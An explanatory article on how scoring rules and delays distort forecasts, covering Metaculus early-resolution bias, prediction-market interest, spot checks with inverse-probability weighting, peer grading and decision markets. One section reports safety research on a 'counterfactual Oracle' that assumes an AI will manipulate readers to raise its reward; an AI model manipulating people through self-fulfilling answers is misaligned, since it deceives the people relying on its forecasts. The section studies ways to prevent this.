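Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so its members have this incentive. Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 of its yes/no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had an answer due on a fixed date, as with "Will Republicans control the US Senate after the 2022 election?" Another 798 could resolve early only as yes, as with "Will Ukraine sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024?", and 197 could resolve early only as no. The remaining 235 were ambiguous or could resolve early either way.

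On fixed-date questions, events that members gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time, which is close to calibrated. On questions that could resolve yes early, events given the same chance happened only 17.1% of the time.

The two groups of questions also differ in topic. Elections account for about 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on the others, and members choose which questions to answer. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the forecasts to give both groups a similar mix of topics, and compared each member's forecasts on one kind of question with their forecasts on the other. This analysis covered 215,581 forecasts from 202 members, each with at least 80 forecasts of each kind.

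For each member, they fitted one straight line per group, relating the forecast q to how often the event happened. The average line for fixed-date questions was −0.051 + 1.067q. For questions that could resolve yes early, the slope was 0.129 lower (standard error 0.012) and the intercept was about the same. The adjustments did not shrink this difference in slope, which was 0.131 without the topic weights and 0.095 in the raw data. Inverting the lines gives the average forecast for events that happen with a given frequency.

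| How often the event happens | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, could resolve yes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

A straight line is only a rough description, since the second line implies a forecast of slightly over 100% at a frequency of 90%. Even forecasts near 100% came true less than 90% of the time on these questions. Across all forecasts, miscalibration added 0.011 to the Brier loss on questions that could resolve yes early, compared with 0.002 on fixed-date questions.

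Impatience alone could produce this gap only if it were strong. At a frequency of 50%, the odds implied by the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.28. The average forecast horizon was 227 days, so on a typical question a yes might come about four months before a no. In that case, members would have to value a point today about twice as much as a point a year from now, since 1.28 cubed is 2.1. People may well discount points on a website that steeply. A 5% annual discount rate would move a forecast of 50% by less than half a percentage point. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that members distorted their forecasts less than a pure score maximizer would, because people like to be honest and may not notice the incentive. If so, the implied discount is even steeper.

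### Do people simply overrate change?

The obvious rival explanation is that people overestimate the chance of wars, resignations and breakthroughs, regardless of how the site rewards forecasts. To test this, Hoga and Lehmann looked at the 197 questions that could resolve "no" early, which had attracted 28,667 forecasts. Impatience should push these forecasts down, and on average they were lower than forecasts on fixed-date events that happened equally often. The pattern was less clear than for questions that could resolve "yes" early. Hoga and Lehmann argue that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to raise forecasts on one kind of question and lower them on the other.

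Hoga and Lehmann's test is evidence against a simple tendency to lean toward yes. It is weaker evidence against a tendency to overrate change, because someone who overestimates the chance of a war also underestimates the chance that peace will last. However, most of the 197 questions were about sports competitions, and a team's elimination is not really the kind of upheaval that people are supposed to overrate. The lower forecasts therefore give some support to impatience as an explanation, but the sample was too small and one-sided for Hoga and Lehmann to repeat their full analysis on it.

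Hoga and Lehmann repeated the analysis with only each member's first forecast on a question, and then with only the last, because members often update their forecasts as the deadline approaches. In the first forecasts, events given a 50% chance happened about 5 points less often if they could occur early than if they had a fixed date. In the last forecasts, the gap was about 3 points. If impatience causes the gap, it should be larger for first forecasts, because members have longer to wait. But the gap might also shrink because people who overrate change correct themselves as uneventful weeks go by. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people identical questions and varying only when they get paid.

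### Averages over time that reward false alarms

Sempere and Lawsen proved that a common way of averaging scores has a similar bias even for perfectly patient forecasters. In 2021, sites that ran on Cultivate Labs software, including Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, let members update their forecasts daily. The sites scored each member by their average Brier loss over the days a question was open. If a question resolved early, the average covered fewer days, so each day counted for more.

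Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year before resolving no. A member reports x for the first two weeks and, if nothing happens, 0 for the other fifty. After a yes, the forecast of x makes up the whole average, but after a no it makes up only 2/52 of it. The expected loss is

0.1 · (1 − x)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · x².

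This is smallest when x is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 0.74, so a member who thinks the probability is 10% should report 74%. A yes carries 26 times as much weight as a no.

The distortion can be even larger. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards, the best report for that day is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/730), or about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% because they mistakenly entered 1 in the formula instead of 0.01. They note that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis with a two-year deadline, would have had a similar structure.

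A site can repair the rule by dividing by the number of days the question was scheduled to stay open, even if it resolves sooner. Each day's forecast then has the same weight whether the answer is yes or no, and the best report in the first example returns to 10%. Questions that resolve early are worth fewer points under this rule. Metaculus already scored this way in 2021, and it puzzled enough new members that the site added an explanation to its help page. The averaging flaw is therefore unlikely to explain much of the bias that Hoga and Lehmann found there.

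Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that the other participants had voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for professional forecasters uses a proper rule. It is unclear whether the public site has changed its rule since 2021.

The flaw also casts some doubt on a technique that Good Judgment's researchers used to win the tournament. They averaged many people's forecasts and then pushed the result toward 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening at the midpoint of a question's life and no chance after that. The flawed average rewards reporting 75% in the first half, so a method that exaggerates can look better than it is. Sempere and Lawsen think this effect was probably small and Good Judgment's lead was large enough to survive it.

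There is little direct evidence that the rule changed anyone's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where they judged the initial consensus far too high. They don't believe that members inflated their forecasts on purpose. Members may have learned from their scores without working out the rule, or those who happened to start high may have risen in the rankings.

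### Tied-up money in prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market have to wait too. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and people read its price as a probability. Suppose an event is nearly impossible, the deadline is a year away and money earns 4% elsewhere. A No contract will almost certainly pay $1, but $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today (1/1.04). Traders who pay more than that for No would earn less than they could elsewhere, so Yes can stay at almost 4 cents even if every trader thinks the event won't happen. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where No traded at about 96 cents for months. Someone who bought No at that price would have earned about 4.2%, but only by tying up the money for most of the year.

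The same reasoning implies a range of stable prices for any event. If traders agree that the chance is 20%, Yes is worth 0.2/1.04 today, or 19.2 cents, and No is worth 0.8/1.04, or 76.9 cents. Buying Yes is worthwhile only below 19.2 cents, and buying No only when Yes costs more than 23.1 cents, so nobody has a reason to trade between those prices. The range extends much further above 20 cents than below it because No costs more, so its buyers give up more interest. For an event with an 80% chance, the range runs from 76.9 to 80.8 cents.

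Tied-up money therefore tends to pull prices toward 50 cents, whereas early resolution raises the price of yes. Both effects raise the yes price of an unlikely event that could happen at any time. If the event is likely, tied-up money tends to lower that price while early resolution raises it.

Studies have found that prices are biased toward 50 cents, but their estimates of the bias vary. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an early prediction market. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline, but with more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. A year's interest at 4% can explain an error of only about 3 points at those prices, so Intrade's traders either wanted much higher returns or had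 other biases.

Gebele and Matthes found that Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more paid off more often than their prices implied, and that the gap widened by about 1.7 points for every extra 100 days until settlement. They estimated how much of this came from waiting by taking the highest prices at each distance from settlement and treating the shortfall from $1 as a discount. Correcting for this discount removed between 48% and 88% of the trend, depending on how they chose the highest prices, and the implied returns averaged 3% to 7% a year. Any doubt traders still had about the outcome would inflate these estimates. The sample also left out markets whose near-certain price later collapsed. A longer wait leaves more time for a collapse, so this filter could have made distant contracts look more underpriced than they were.

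Maresca tried to isolate the effect of waiting by simulating 400 markets, each with ten traders played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each market's event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws from it. Traders could also invest in a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky one that averaged 10%. The final price was off by 2.0 points on average when the event was four days away and by 2.8 points when it was two years away. A theoretical model had predicted a bias of about 6 points at two years.

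Maresca suggests that real long-dated markets do worse partly because their events are more uncertain. Greater uncertainty could explain larger errors, but not why events priced at 20 cents happen less than 20% of the time. Language models instructed to maximize their final wealth may also trade more rationally than people do.

### Paying interest on open positions

Exchanges have started to pay traders for waiting. In October 2024, the US exchange Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. The rate can change at any time, and Kalshi's help page lists it as 3.50% for customers with an average balance of at least $250. In September 2025, Polymarket introduced a 4% reward "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but only on selected markets, such as the winner of the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027. In July 2026, the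 brokerage Interactive Brokers was paying 3.13% on the value of its customers' forecast contracts.

If an exchange pays interest at the rate traders could earn elsewhere, a holder of No loses nothing by waiting, and the price of a near-impossible event can fall almost to zero. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the extra pricing error in two-year markets. It had a larger effect on participation. Traders ended up with 75% of their wealth in the four-day markets but only 17% in the two-year markets, and interest raised the two-year share to 62%.

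Real exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value, so the income shrinks if the price falls. A trader who spends $500 on contracts that drop to half their price earns interest on only $250. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This is what one would expect if interest helps, but the exchanges also differ in customers, fees and rules. They also warn that Polymarket's selective reward could backfire. A trader can collect 4% without betting on the outcome by holding both Yes and No in an eligible market, and then demand a higher return in markets that pay no reward. Gebele and Matthes did not find clear evidence of this in their data.

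An exchange can also release some of the money early. In a race between A, B and C, a No on A and a No on B together pay at least $1 whoever wins, and a second dollar if C wins. Polymarket lets traders exchange such a pair for $1 and a Yes on C, so they get the first dollar immediately and wait only for the payout on C. With more candidates, each No contract has a smaller share of the discount for waiting. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in these markets stay closer to $1, especially when there are many candidates.

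### Repairs for forecasting sites

A forecasting site could likewise make rewards grow with time, by multiplying a score awarded after t years by e^(rt). This exactly cancels a discount rate of r, but forecasters have different rates and the site can't observe them. The five-year question in the table has a real probability of 0.30. If rewards grow by 10% a year, a forecaster who discounts at 10% will report 0.30. One who discounts at 20% still has a reason to overstate the probability and report 0.36, while one who discounts at 5% does best by understating it and reporting 0.27.

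Releasing all scores on a fixed date avoids this problem. Forecasters then receive their scores at the same time whether the answer is yes or no, so honesty is best at any discount rate. Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best option for most purposes because it is simple. It does weaken the incentive to put in effort, since at a 10% discount rate a point in five years is worth only about 0.61 points today. A site also can't delay gains in reputation, since an analyst who predicted a war gets credit on the day it starts.

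A series of dated questions gives forecasters some feedback sooner. A site can ask whether X will happen by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, as well as by 2030, and pay for each forecast when its date arrives. The forecasts also give a rough picture of when the forecaster expects X. The site has to keep to the schedule even if X happens early. If X happens in 2027, all the later questions are settled at once, and paying for them immediately would bring back the bias. Forecasters have more questions to answer, and those with distant dates still offer only a weak incentive.

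Hoga and Lehmann consider two other remedies less promising. Removing rewards would remove the incentive to be accurate along with the bias, and it is hard to do because the only reward for most of the forecasts they studied was reputation. Correcting forecasts afterwards requires knowing how far each person's forecast was from what they believed. Some schemes avoid the wait by scoring early forecasts against later ones, but the later forecasts are only a substitute for the outcome.

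### Training models on open questions

A language model in training also has to wait for its scores if the questions are still open. *FutureWorld* keeps the wait to about a day. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a model 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question, and the system stores every forecast and the searches behind it. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. *FutureWorld* trained three openly available models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. On the same 500 test questions, the models' accuracy generally rose over those days, and their Brier losses and calibration errors fell.

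The system loses a lot of data by waiting only a short time. Over five days, it couldn't find an answer at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of the questions, because sources published late or events were postponed. It discarded those questions, or about 700 of each day's 2,000 forecasts at that rate.

The training method doesn't discount delayed rewards, but a strict cutoff has much the same effect as extreme impatience. An answer available at 20:30 counts in full, while one that appears an hour later is ignored. The cutoff biases the reward if one answer tends to appear sooner than the other. Suppose the system finds the answer in time for 75% of the questions that resolve yes and 62% of those that resolve no. For an event with a 20% chance, the best report is then about 23%. The bias may be small, because many of the questions concern temperatures or prices, where the same published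 figure settles the question either way.

The system could recover some of the lost questions by checking for answers again later. *FutureWorld* already waits two days in its daily benchmark, which tests models without training them, so that more questions have answers. Questions that take a year to resolve are harder to use. If a developer started a new batch every day, rewards would arrive daily after the first year. But they would be for forecasts made by a year-old version of the model, which the developer might have replaced by then.

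## Random spot checks and inverse-probability weighting

Some outcomes stay unknown until someone pays to investigate them. For example, to learn whether a published result holds up, researchers have to run the experiment again. A scorer who can't afford to investigate every forecast can spot-check them, scoring only those selected by a random draw.

If a site checks each forecast with the same nonzero probability and gives unchecked forecasts a score of zero, honesty remains optimal, because that probability multiplies every report's expected score equally. The draw must be unpredictable, since a forecaster who knew which questions would count could ignore the others. Rare checks weaken the incentive to be accurate, just as an unlikely condition does for a called-off question. The site can restore the original incentive by dividing the scores it awards by the probability of a check, which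 means multiplying them by 20 if it checks 5% of forecasts.

### When the report affects the chance of a check

Checkers often want to check some forecasts at a higher rate than others. A journal might prefer to investigate claims that forecasters doubt, and a safety inspector might prefer to check forecasts that sound alarming. Suppose a site checks each forecast with a probability equal to the reported probability, so that it checks a report of 0.9 nine times out of ten. Unchecked forecasts score zero, and the forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.5.

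If the score is the penalty −(q − y)², the forecaster's expected score is −q · [0.25 + (q − 0.5)²]. This is negative for every report except 0, which the site never checks, so the best report is 0.

If the site instead uses the reward 1 − (q − y)², the expected score is q · [0.75 − (q − 0.5)²], or 0.5q + q² − q³. Its slope, 0.5 + 2q − 3q², is zero at q = (2 + √10)/6, so the best report is about 0.86.

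| Report (and chance of a check) | Expected score under the penalty | Expected score under the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.078 | 0.172 |
| 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | −0.234 | 0.516 |
| 0.86 | −0.326 | 0.534 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.500 |

The two rules differ only by a constant of 1, but that constant determines whether a check can only lower the forecaster's score (the penalty) or only raise it (the reward). Adding a constant is normally harmless because the forecaster gets it whatever they report. Here they get it only if the site checks them, so it adds q to their expected score and acts as a bonus for high reports.

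No other constant solves the problem. If the site adds k to the penalty, the slope of the expected score at the honest report is k − p(1 − p). The honest report can be best only if k equals p(1 − p), so the site would have to know the forecaster's belief to choose k.

### Dividing by the chance of a check

Let c(q) be the probability that the site checks a report of q, and let T(q, y) be what it pays after a check. The forecaster expects

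c(q) · [p · T(q, 1) + (1 − p) · T(q, 0)].

The site can make this equal the ordinary expected score by setting T(q, y) = S(q, y)/c(q), because c(q) then cancels. This is called inverse-probability weighting. In the example, the site would double the score of a checked report of 0.5 and multiply the score of a checked report of 0.1 by ten. Adding a constant to S is again harmless, because the site divides the constant by c(q) too.

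The division fails if c(q) is zero. The site in the example never checks a report of 0, so that report still receives no penalty, while every other report receives an average penalty of at least 0.25. The site could fix this by setting a minimum chance of a check, for example by checking a report of q with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. It would then check a report of 0 one time in 20 and multiply the usual score by 20.

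*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the problem to an overwhelmed teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will study for those and neglect the rest. Suppose a test has four questions, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chances of being graded. If the assistant multiplies the score on the graded question by 2.5, 3.33, 5 or 10 respectively, each student's expected grade is the sum of their scores on all four.

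Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper scheme of this kind needs a random choice with full support, meaning that every option has a probability above zero. If the assistant never grades the fourth question, two forecasters who disagree only about that question expect the same payment from any given report, so the scheme cannot make honest reporting the only best choice for both. The forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance. The scorer can even choose them after reading the forecasts, as long as forecasters trust that every probability will be above zero and that the scorer will divide by the right one.

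### What rare checks cost

At a 5% spot-check rate, inverse-probability weighting turns a Brier loss of 0.25 into a loss of 5 one time in 20 and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5 · √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.09. At a 1% rate, the loss is 25 one time in 100 and zero otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 2.49.

This noise makes it harder to tell how good a forecaster is. For a forecaster who correctly reports 0.7 on many independent questions, a site that scores every question needs about 340 of them to estimate the average loss with a standard error of 0.01. If the site instead checks a random 5% and weights those scores by inverse probability, it needs about 15,100 questions and checks about 755 of them.

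A site can remove some of the noise by recording part of the loss up front. For a report of q, it records q(1 − q), the loss an honest forecaster expects. If it later checks the forecast, it adds the actual loss minus this amount, divided by the checking rate. The expected total is unchanged. A report of 0.5 loses 0.25 whatever happens, so the site records 0.25 immediately and a check adds nothing. For a report of 0.7, the site records 0.21, and a check subtracts 2.4 after a yes or adds 5.6 after a no. The site then needs only about 340 checks to reach the same standard error, which is the number of forecasts it would need if it scored all of them. Chen and colleagues' general formula allows for this because it divides only the part of the score that depends on the outcome.

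Large penalties also run into limited liability, meaning that people can't pay more than they have. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.7 and can lose at most 5 points, again with 5% checks and no upfront charge. If the forecast is checked and the outcome is no, any report above 0.5 would carry a penalty of more than 5 points, so the forecaster loses just 5. Among these reports, 1 is the best choice because it also carries no penalty if the outcome is yes. Reporting 1 instead of 0.7 lowers their expected loss from 0.138 to 0.075. Paying rewards instead of charging penalties avoids the problem, but the site then has to fund prizes of up to 20 points per checked forecast.

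Risk aversion also pulls reports toward 0.5 under the Brier score, because a report of 0.5 earns the same score whether the outcome is yes or no. Spot checks at a flat rate don't make this worse by themselves, since forecasters get zero for an unchecked forecast whatever they reported, but multiplying the checked scores does. Suppose a forecaster would give up about 0.05 points to avoid a coin flip between winning and losing one point, and this caution doesn't depend on wealth. If the forecaster's belief is 0.7, the best report is 0.69 when the site scores every forecast, but about 0.605 when it scores 5% of forecasts and multiplies their scores by 20.

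Lottery-style payments can remove this distortion. A site that pays in chances to win a fixed prize might give a forecast with a Brier loss of 0.09 a 91% chance. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, anyone who maximizes expected utility wants the highest chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. This still works if the site checks forecasts at a flat rate. If the rate depends on the report, dividing the chance by the rate could give a result above 100%, so the site has to multiply all the chances by the lowest rate it uses. The incentive on every forecast is then only as strong as on the forecasts the site checks least.

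*Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) applies the same idea to betting pools. Suppose two people each bet $10, and an ordinary proper scheme would return $12 to the first and $8 to the second. In the lottery version, the first has a 60% chance of taking the whole $20 and the second has a 40% chance. Each person's expected payment is unchanged, so they still have an incentive to be honest, and neither can lose more than the $10 they bet.

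All these repairs assume that the scorer knows the true checking rate. If it divides by 5% when the true rate is 4%, every score shrinks by a fifth, but the best report stays the same. An error that varies with the answer or the report does change the best report. If staff check 6% of the questions whose answer is yes and 4% of the others, yes has 1.5 times the weight of no, and someone who believes 0.5 should report 0.6. If the rate instead rises steadily from 4% for a report of 0 to 6% for a report of 1, the same person should report about 0.45 under the penalty and 0.64 under the reward. With the upfront charge, even a uniform error changes the best report, because the site collects the charge whether or not it checks. If the true rate is 4% rather than 5%, the best report for a belief of 0.7 rises to about 0.77.

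Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, raises a similar objection to choosing real actions at random to score forecasts about them, since people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Hudson adds that when these probabilities are very small, training a model requires very large amounts of data. A developer who audits only a tiny share of a model's outputs would also need very large amounts of data.

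### Checking a sample of scientific claims

The largest attempt to score forecasts this way was part of SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of social science. A team called Replication Markets ran prediction markets on whether 3,000 published claims would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (*Replication Markets*, 2020) expected about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with existing data, or roughly one for every 12 claims. Their design pays traders only on the claims that researchers test, and divides each payment by the claim's probability of being tested. In their simple example, that probability is 5% for every claim.

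Liu and colleagues worried that traders would guess which studies researchers were likely to replicate and concentrate on those. Results would also take about a year, so the team awarded monthly prizes based on an estimate of accuracy that didn't require replication results. In the first round, 218 traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, an average of fewer than six per claim.

SCORE could not test papers with known probabilities. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the program selected papers at random, but feasibility, resources and the availability of researchers determined which ones were tested. Researchers completed replications of 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, covering 16% of those in psychology and 7% of those in political science. Traders could see a paper's field, so this difference alone would not reward misreporting.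 Without the right weights, though, it would give them less reason to work on political science than on psychology.

Selection would be a bigger problem if sound studies were easier to repeat. Another part of SCORE, in which researchers reran the original analyses, gives some reason to suspect that they are. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that they got at least approximately the same result for 91% of papers that shared data and code, and for 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. These reruns used old data, so they don't establish how selection affected the replications. If claims that would replicate were 1.5 times as likely to be tested, a trader who thought a claim had a 50% chance of replicating would again do best by acting as if the chance were 60%.

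The forecasts were still informative. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares them with 37 of the replications and finds that the markets classified 73% correctly. The team had hoped for over 80%, according to its invitation to forecasters, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*. But four earlier projects, which tested every claim they asked about, also scored 73%, on 104 claims. Rare checks therefore did not obviously reduce accuracy, though the claims were different and a sample of 37 has a standard error of about 7 points. A second SCORE team, which used structured group discussion instead of a market, classified 68% correctly, or about two fewer papers.

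A smaller project used exact weights. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists 100 tokens each, worth $50, to trade on 41 published experiments. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. A correct share in one of the 24 studies chosen by price paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2/17 chance of selection, so a correct share in one of the two drawn paid 17/2, or 8.5, tokens. Traders made about 108 trades per study.

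Ten of the top 12 studies replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The market's Brier loss on all 26 studies was 0.188, compared with 0.202 for an unpaid survey of the same people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Market prices and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.9. People apparently gave informative answers without payment, so the project shows that exact weighting is practical but provides little evidence about whether it made anyone more honest.

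The project also shows how noisy a weighted estimate can be. Fourteen of the 26 studies replicated, all of them in the top or bottom group, so neither random pick replicated. Each random pick stands for 8.5 studies, so the weighted estimate for all 41 is 14/41, or 34%. The estimate would have been 55% if one of the two had replicated and 76% if both had.

### Spot checks in peer grading

In large classes, students sometimes grade each other's essays, and teaching assistants check some of the grades. The students report grades instead of probabilities, and the main worry is that they won't read the essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study a simple remedy in which there is a fixed probability that an assistant also grades the essay. If the assistant does, the student grader's reward depends on whether the two grades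 agree. Otherwise the reward is a constant. The constant doesn't affect which grade is best to report, because the probability of a check is the same for every grade.

Suppose that 60% of essays deserve a pass, and that students and assistants who read an essay each judge it correctly 90% of the time. A student who reads it and reports honestly agrees with the assistant 82% of the time, and one who passes everything unread agrees 58% of the time. Reading raises the chance of agreement by 24 percentage points. If the effort of reading is equivalent to 5% of the reward for agreeing, the assistant must check at least 0.05/0.24, or 21%, of the grades to make reading worthwhile.

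When the spot-check rate is high enough, honest grading is a student's best strategy whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues show that replacing the constant reward with one for agreeing with classmates would require more checks under the schemes they examined. Classmates can agree with little effort by all judging an essay on its length or grammar. An earlier study by the same researchers reported that the fixed-rate system worked well over three years in a large class.

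Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, prove that assistants can do less work if the checking rate depends on the grade a student reports. In their scheme, students can earn the reward only if an assistant checks them. In the example above, assistants need to check only about 14% of passes and 19% of fails, or 16% overall. The higher rate for fails makes reporting a fail more attractive, which offsets the temptation to pass everything. The same effect pushed the forecaster's report up to 0.86, but here the designers chose the rates so that it favors honesty. If several students grade the same essay, the best scheme sometimes doesn't use an assistant's grade to check some of them, even though it is already available. The proof covers only two possible grades and assumes that reading takes every student the same effort.

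Working systems apply spot checks more loosely. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes software that by default selects an instructor-chosen number of assignments uniformly at random. An assistant grades each selected assignment, then rates the students' reviews of it on a 10-point scale. Instructors can aim the checks at high grades, and assistants can add others, for example where reviewers disagree. Such targeting may catch more careless grading, but aiming checks at high grades also gives students who want to avoid a check a reason not to give them. In very large classes, checking even a small fixed percentage of assignments is a lot of work. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) proposes a hierarchy of student reviewers that keeps the instructor's workload constant however many students enroll.

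### Scoring an AI only when nobody reads its forecast

Random checks can also deal with forecasts that change the outcome, such as the newspaper's published probability of a bank run. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an "Oracle", an AI that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the Oracle can manipulate its readers and will do so if this raises its reward. Its proposed "counterfactual Oracle" earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer.

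After the AI answers, a random draw decides whether people read the answer or an automated system scores it. Most of the time, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer, and the system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. As with a called-off question, only the scored cases affect the AI's incentives, so it does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. Its answer can't influence the outcome in those cases because nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes and effects. The reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read the answer, so the AI gains nothing by influencing those events.

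Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 with no published prediction therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. A network scored on published predictions could have eliminated its error by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual network learned to predict 6, the profit with no published prediction, so its error fell to zero when the prediction was erased but not when it was published.

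That remaining error is the main drawback for a reader who wants to know what will actually happen, but it can be an advantage for warnings. If an AI predicts an accident and people prevent it, the prediction was useful even though it turned out false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that risk forecasts should defeat themselves in this way.

The design also uses up a lot of questions, because the AI learns only from erasures. At a 1% erasure rate, getting 1,000 scored rounds takes an average of 100,000 rounds, although each round can include many questions. Raising the rate speeds up learning but throws away more answers, some of which people may have needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so no real answers are erased. The answers then depend on how well that model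 represents a world in which nobody reads them.

The scheme also limits what people can ask. An automated system must be able to find the outcome without using the AI's answer, and the AI must not be able to manipulate that system. A question about whether a new treatment works is useful only if doctors will test the treatment even after an erasure. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question. The first Oracle would then score best by predicting what happens when people read the second Oracle's answer, and that answer could be self-fulfilling.

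## Forecasts that decide which outcome is observed

People often ask for forecasts to help them make a choice. A company deciding between solar and wind power might ask how likely each investment is to make a profit, then pick the one that looks better. The forecasts therefore determine which of them can be scored, because the company will never learn how the other investment would have turned out.

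The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets of this kind in 1999 and called them decision markets. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. Called-off bets like these reward honesty when the forecaster can't affect the condition, but traders in a decision market can affect it through their forecasts.

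### How a lie about wind can pay

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader to act agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving on the forecast they replace. A trader who changes a forecast from r to q earns

2(r − y)² − 2(q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the investment makes a profit and 0 if it makes a loss.

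An honest trader lowers the forecast for solar to 1/3 and leaves wind at 2/5. The company then chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar. The trader earns 0 because they didn't change the forecast for wind.

Suppose the trader instead lowers solar to 1/3 and claims that wind has no chance of a profit. The company now chooses solar. The trader earns 2/3 of a point if solar makes a loss and loses 2/3 if it makes a profit. They think the probability of a loss is 2/3, so they expect to earn 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The trader loses no points for lying about wind, but the lie leaves the company with a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

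A forecaster working alone can have a different reason to lie. Suppose the forecaster wants to minimize its expected Brier loss, and the decision maker must choose between two options with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first option, and the expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. In both examples the forecaster is honest about the option the decision maker takes, so checking past forecasts against results would not reveal the lie.

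Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty the only best policy for every trader in the market. Hudson explains that they also proved that, with a single forecaster, no symmetric rule can guarantee that the decision maker chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, gives the same scores if "success" and "failure" swap labels.

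### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues extended the result from always taking the favorite to any method that sometimes gives an option no chance at all. They call a market strictly proper if an honest forecast has the highest expected payment, and no other forecast does as well, whatever final forecasts the market reaches. Let R(a) be the probability that the decision maker takes option a, given those final forecasts. Let p(a) be a trader's probability that option a would succeed, and S(a, y) the payment for the trader's report if the decision maker takes option a and the result is y. The trader expects

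Σ R(a) · [p(a) · S(a, 1) + (1 − p(a)) · S(a, 0)],

where the sum runs over all the options.

If R(b) is zero for some option b, a trader's belief about b does not affect the sum. Two traders who disagree only about b then have the same best reports, as with the test question that is never graded, so honest reporting can't be the only best choice for both. A strictly proper market therefore needs full support. Full support is also enough, because the decision maker can divide each payment by the probability it gave to the option it took, as with spot checks.

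The definition is demanding because honest forecasting must be best even for someone who knows how the market will end. Traders who are unsure which option will win have some reason to forecast all of them well, but the last trader already knows which will win and lacks that reason.

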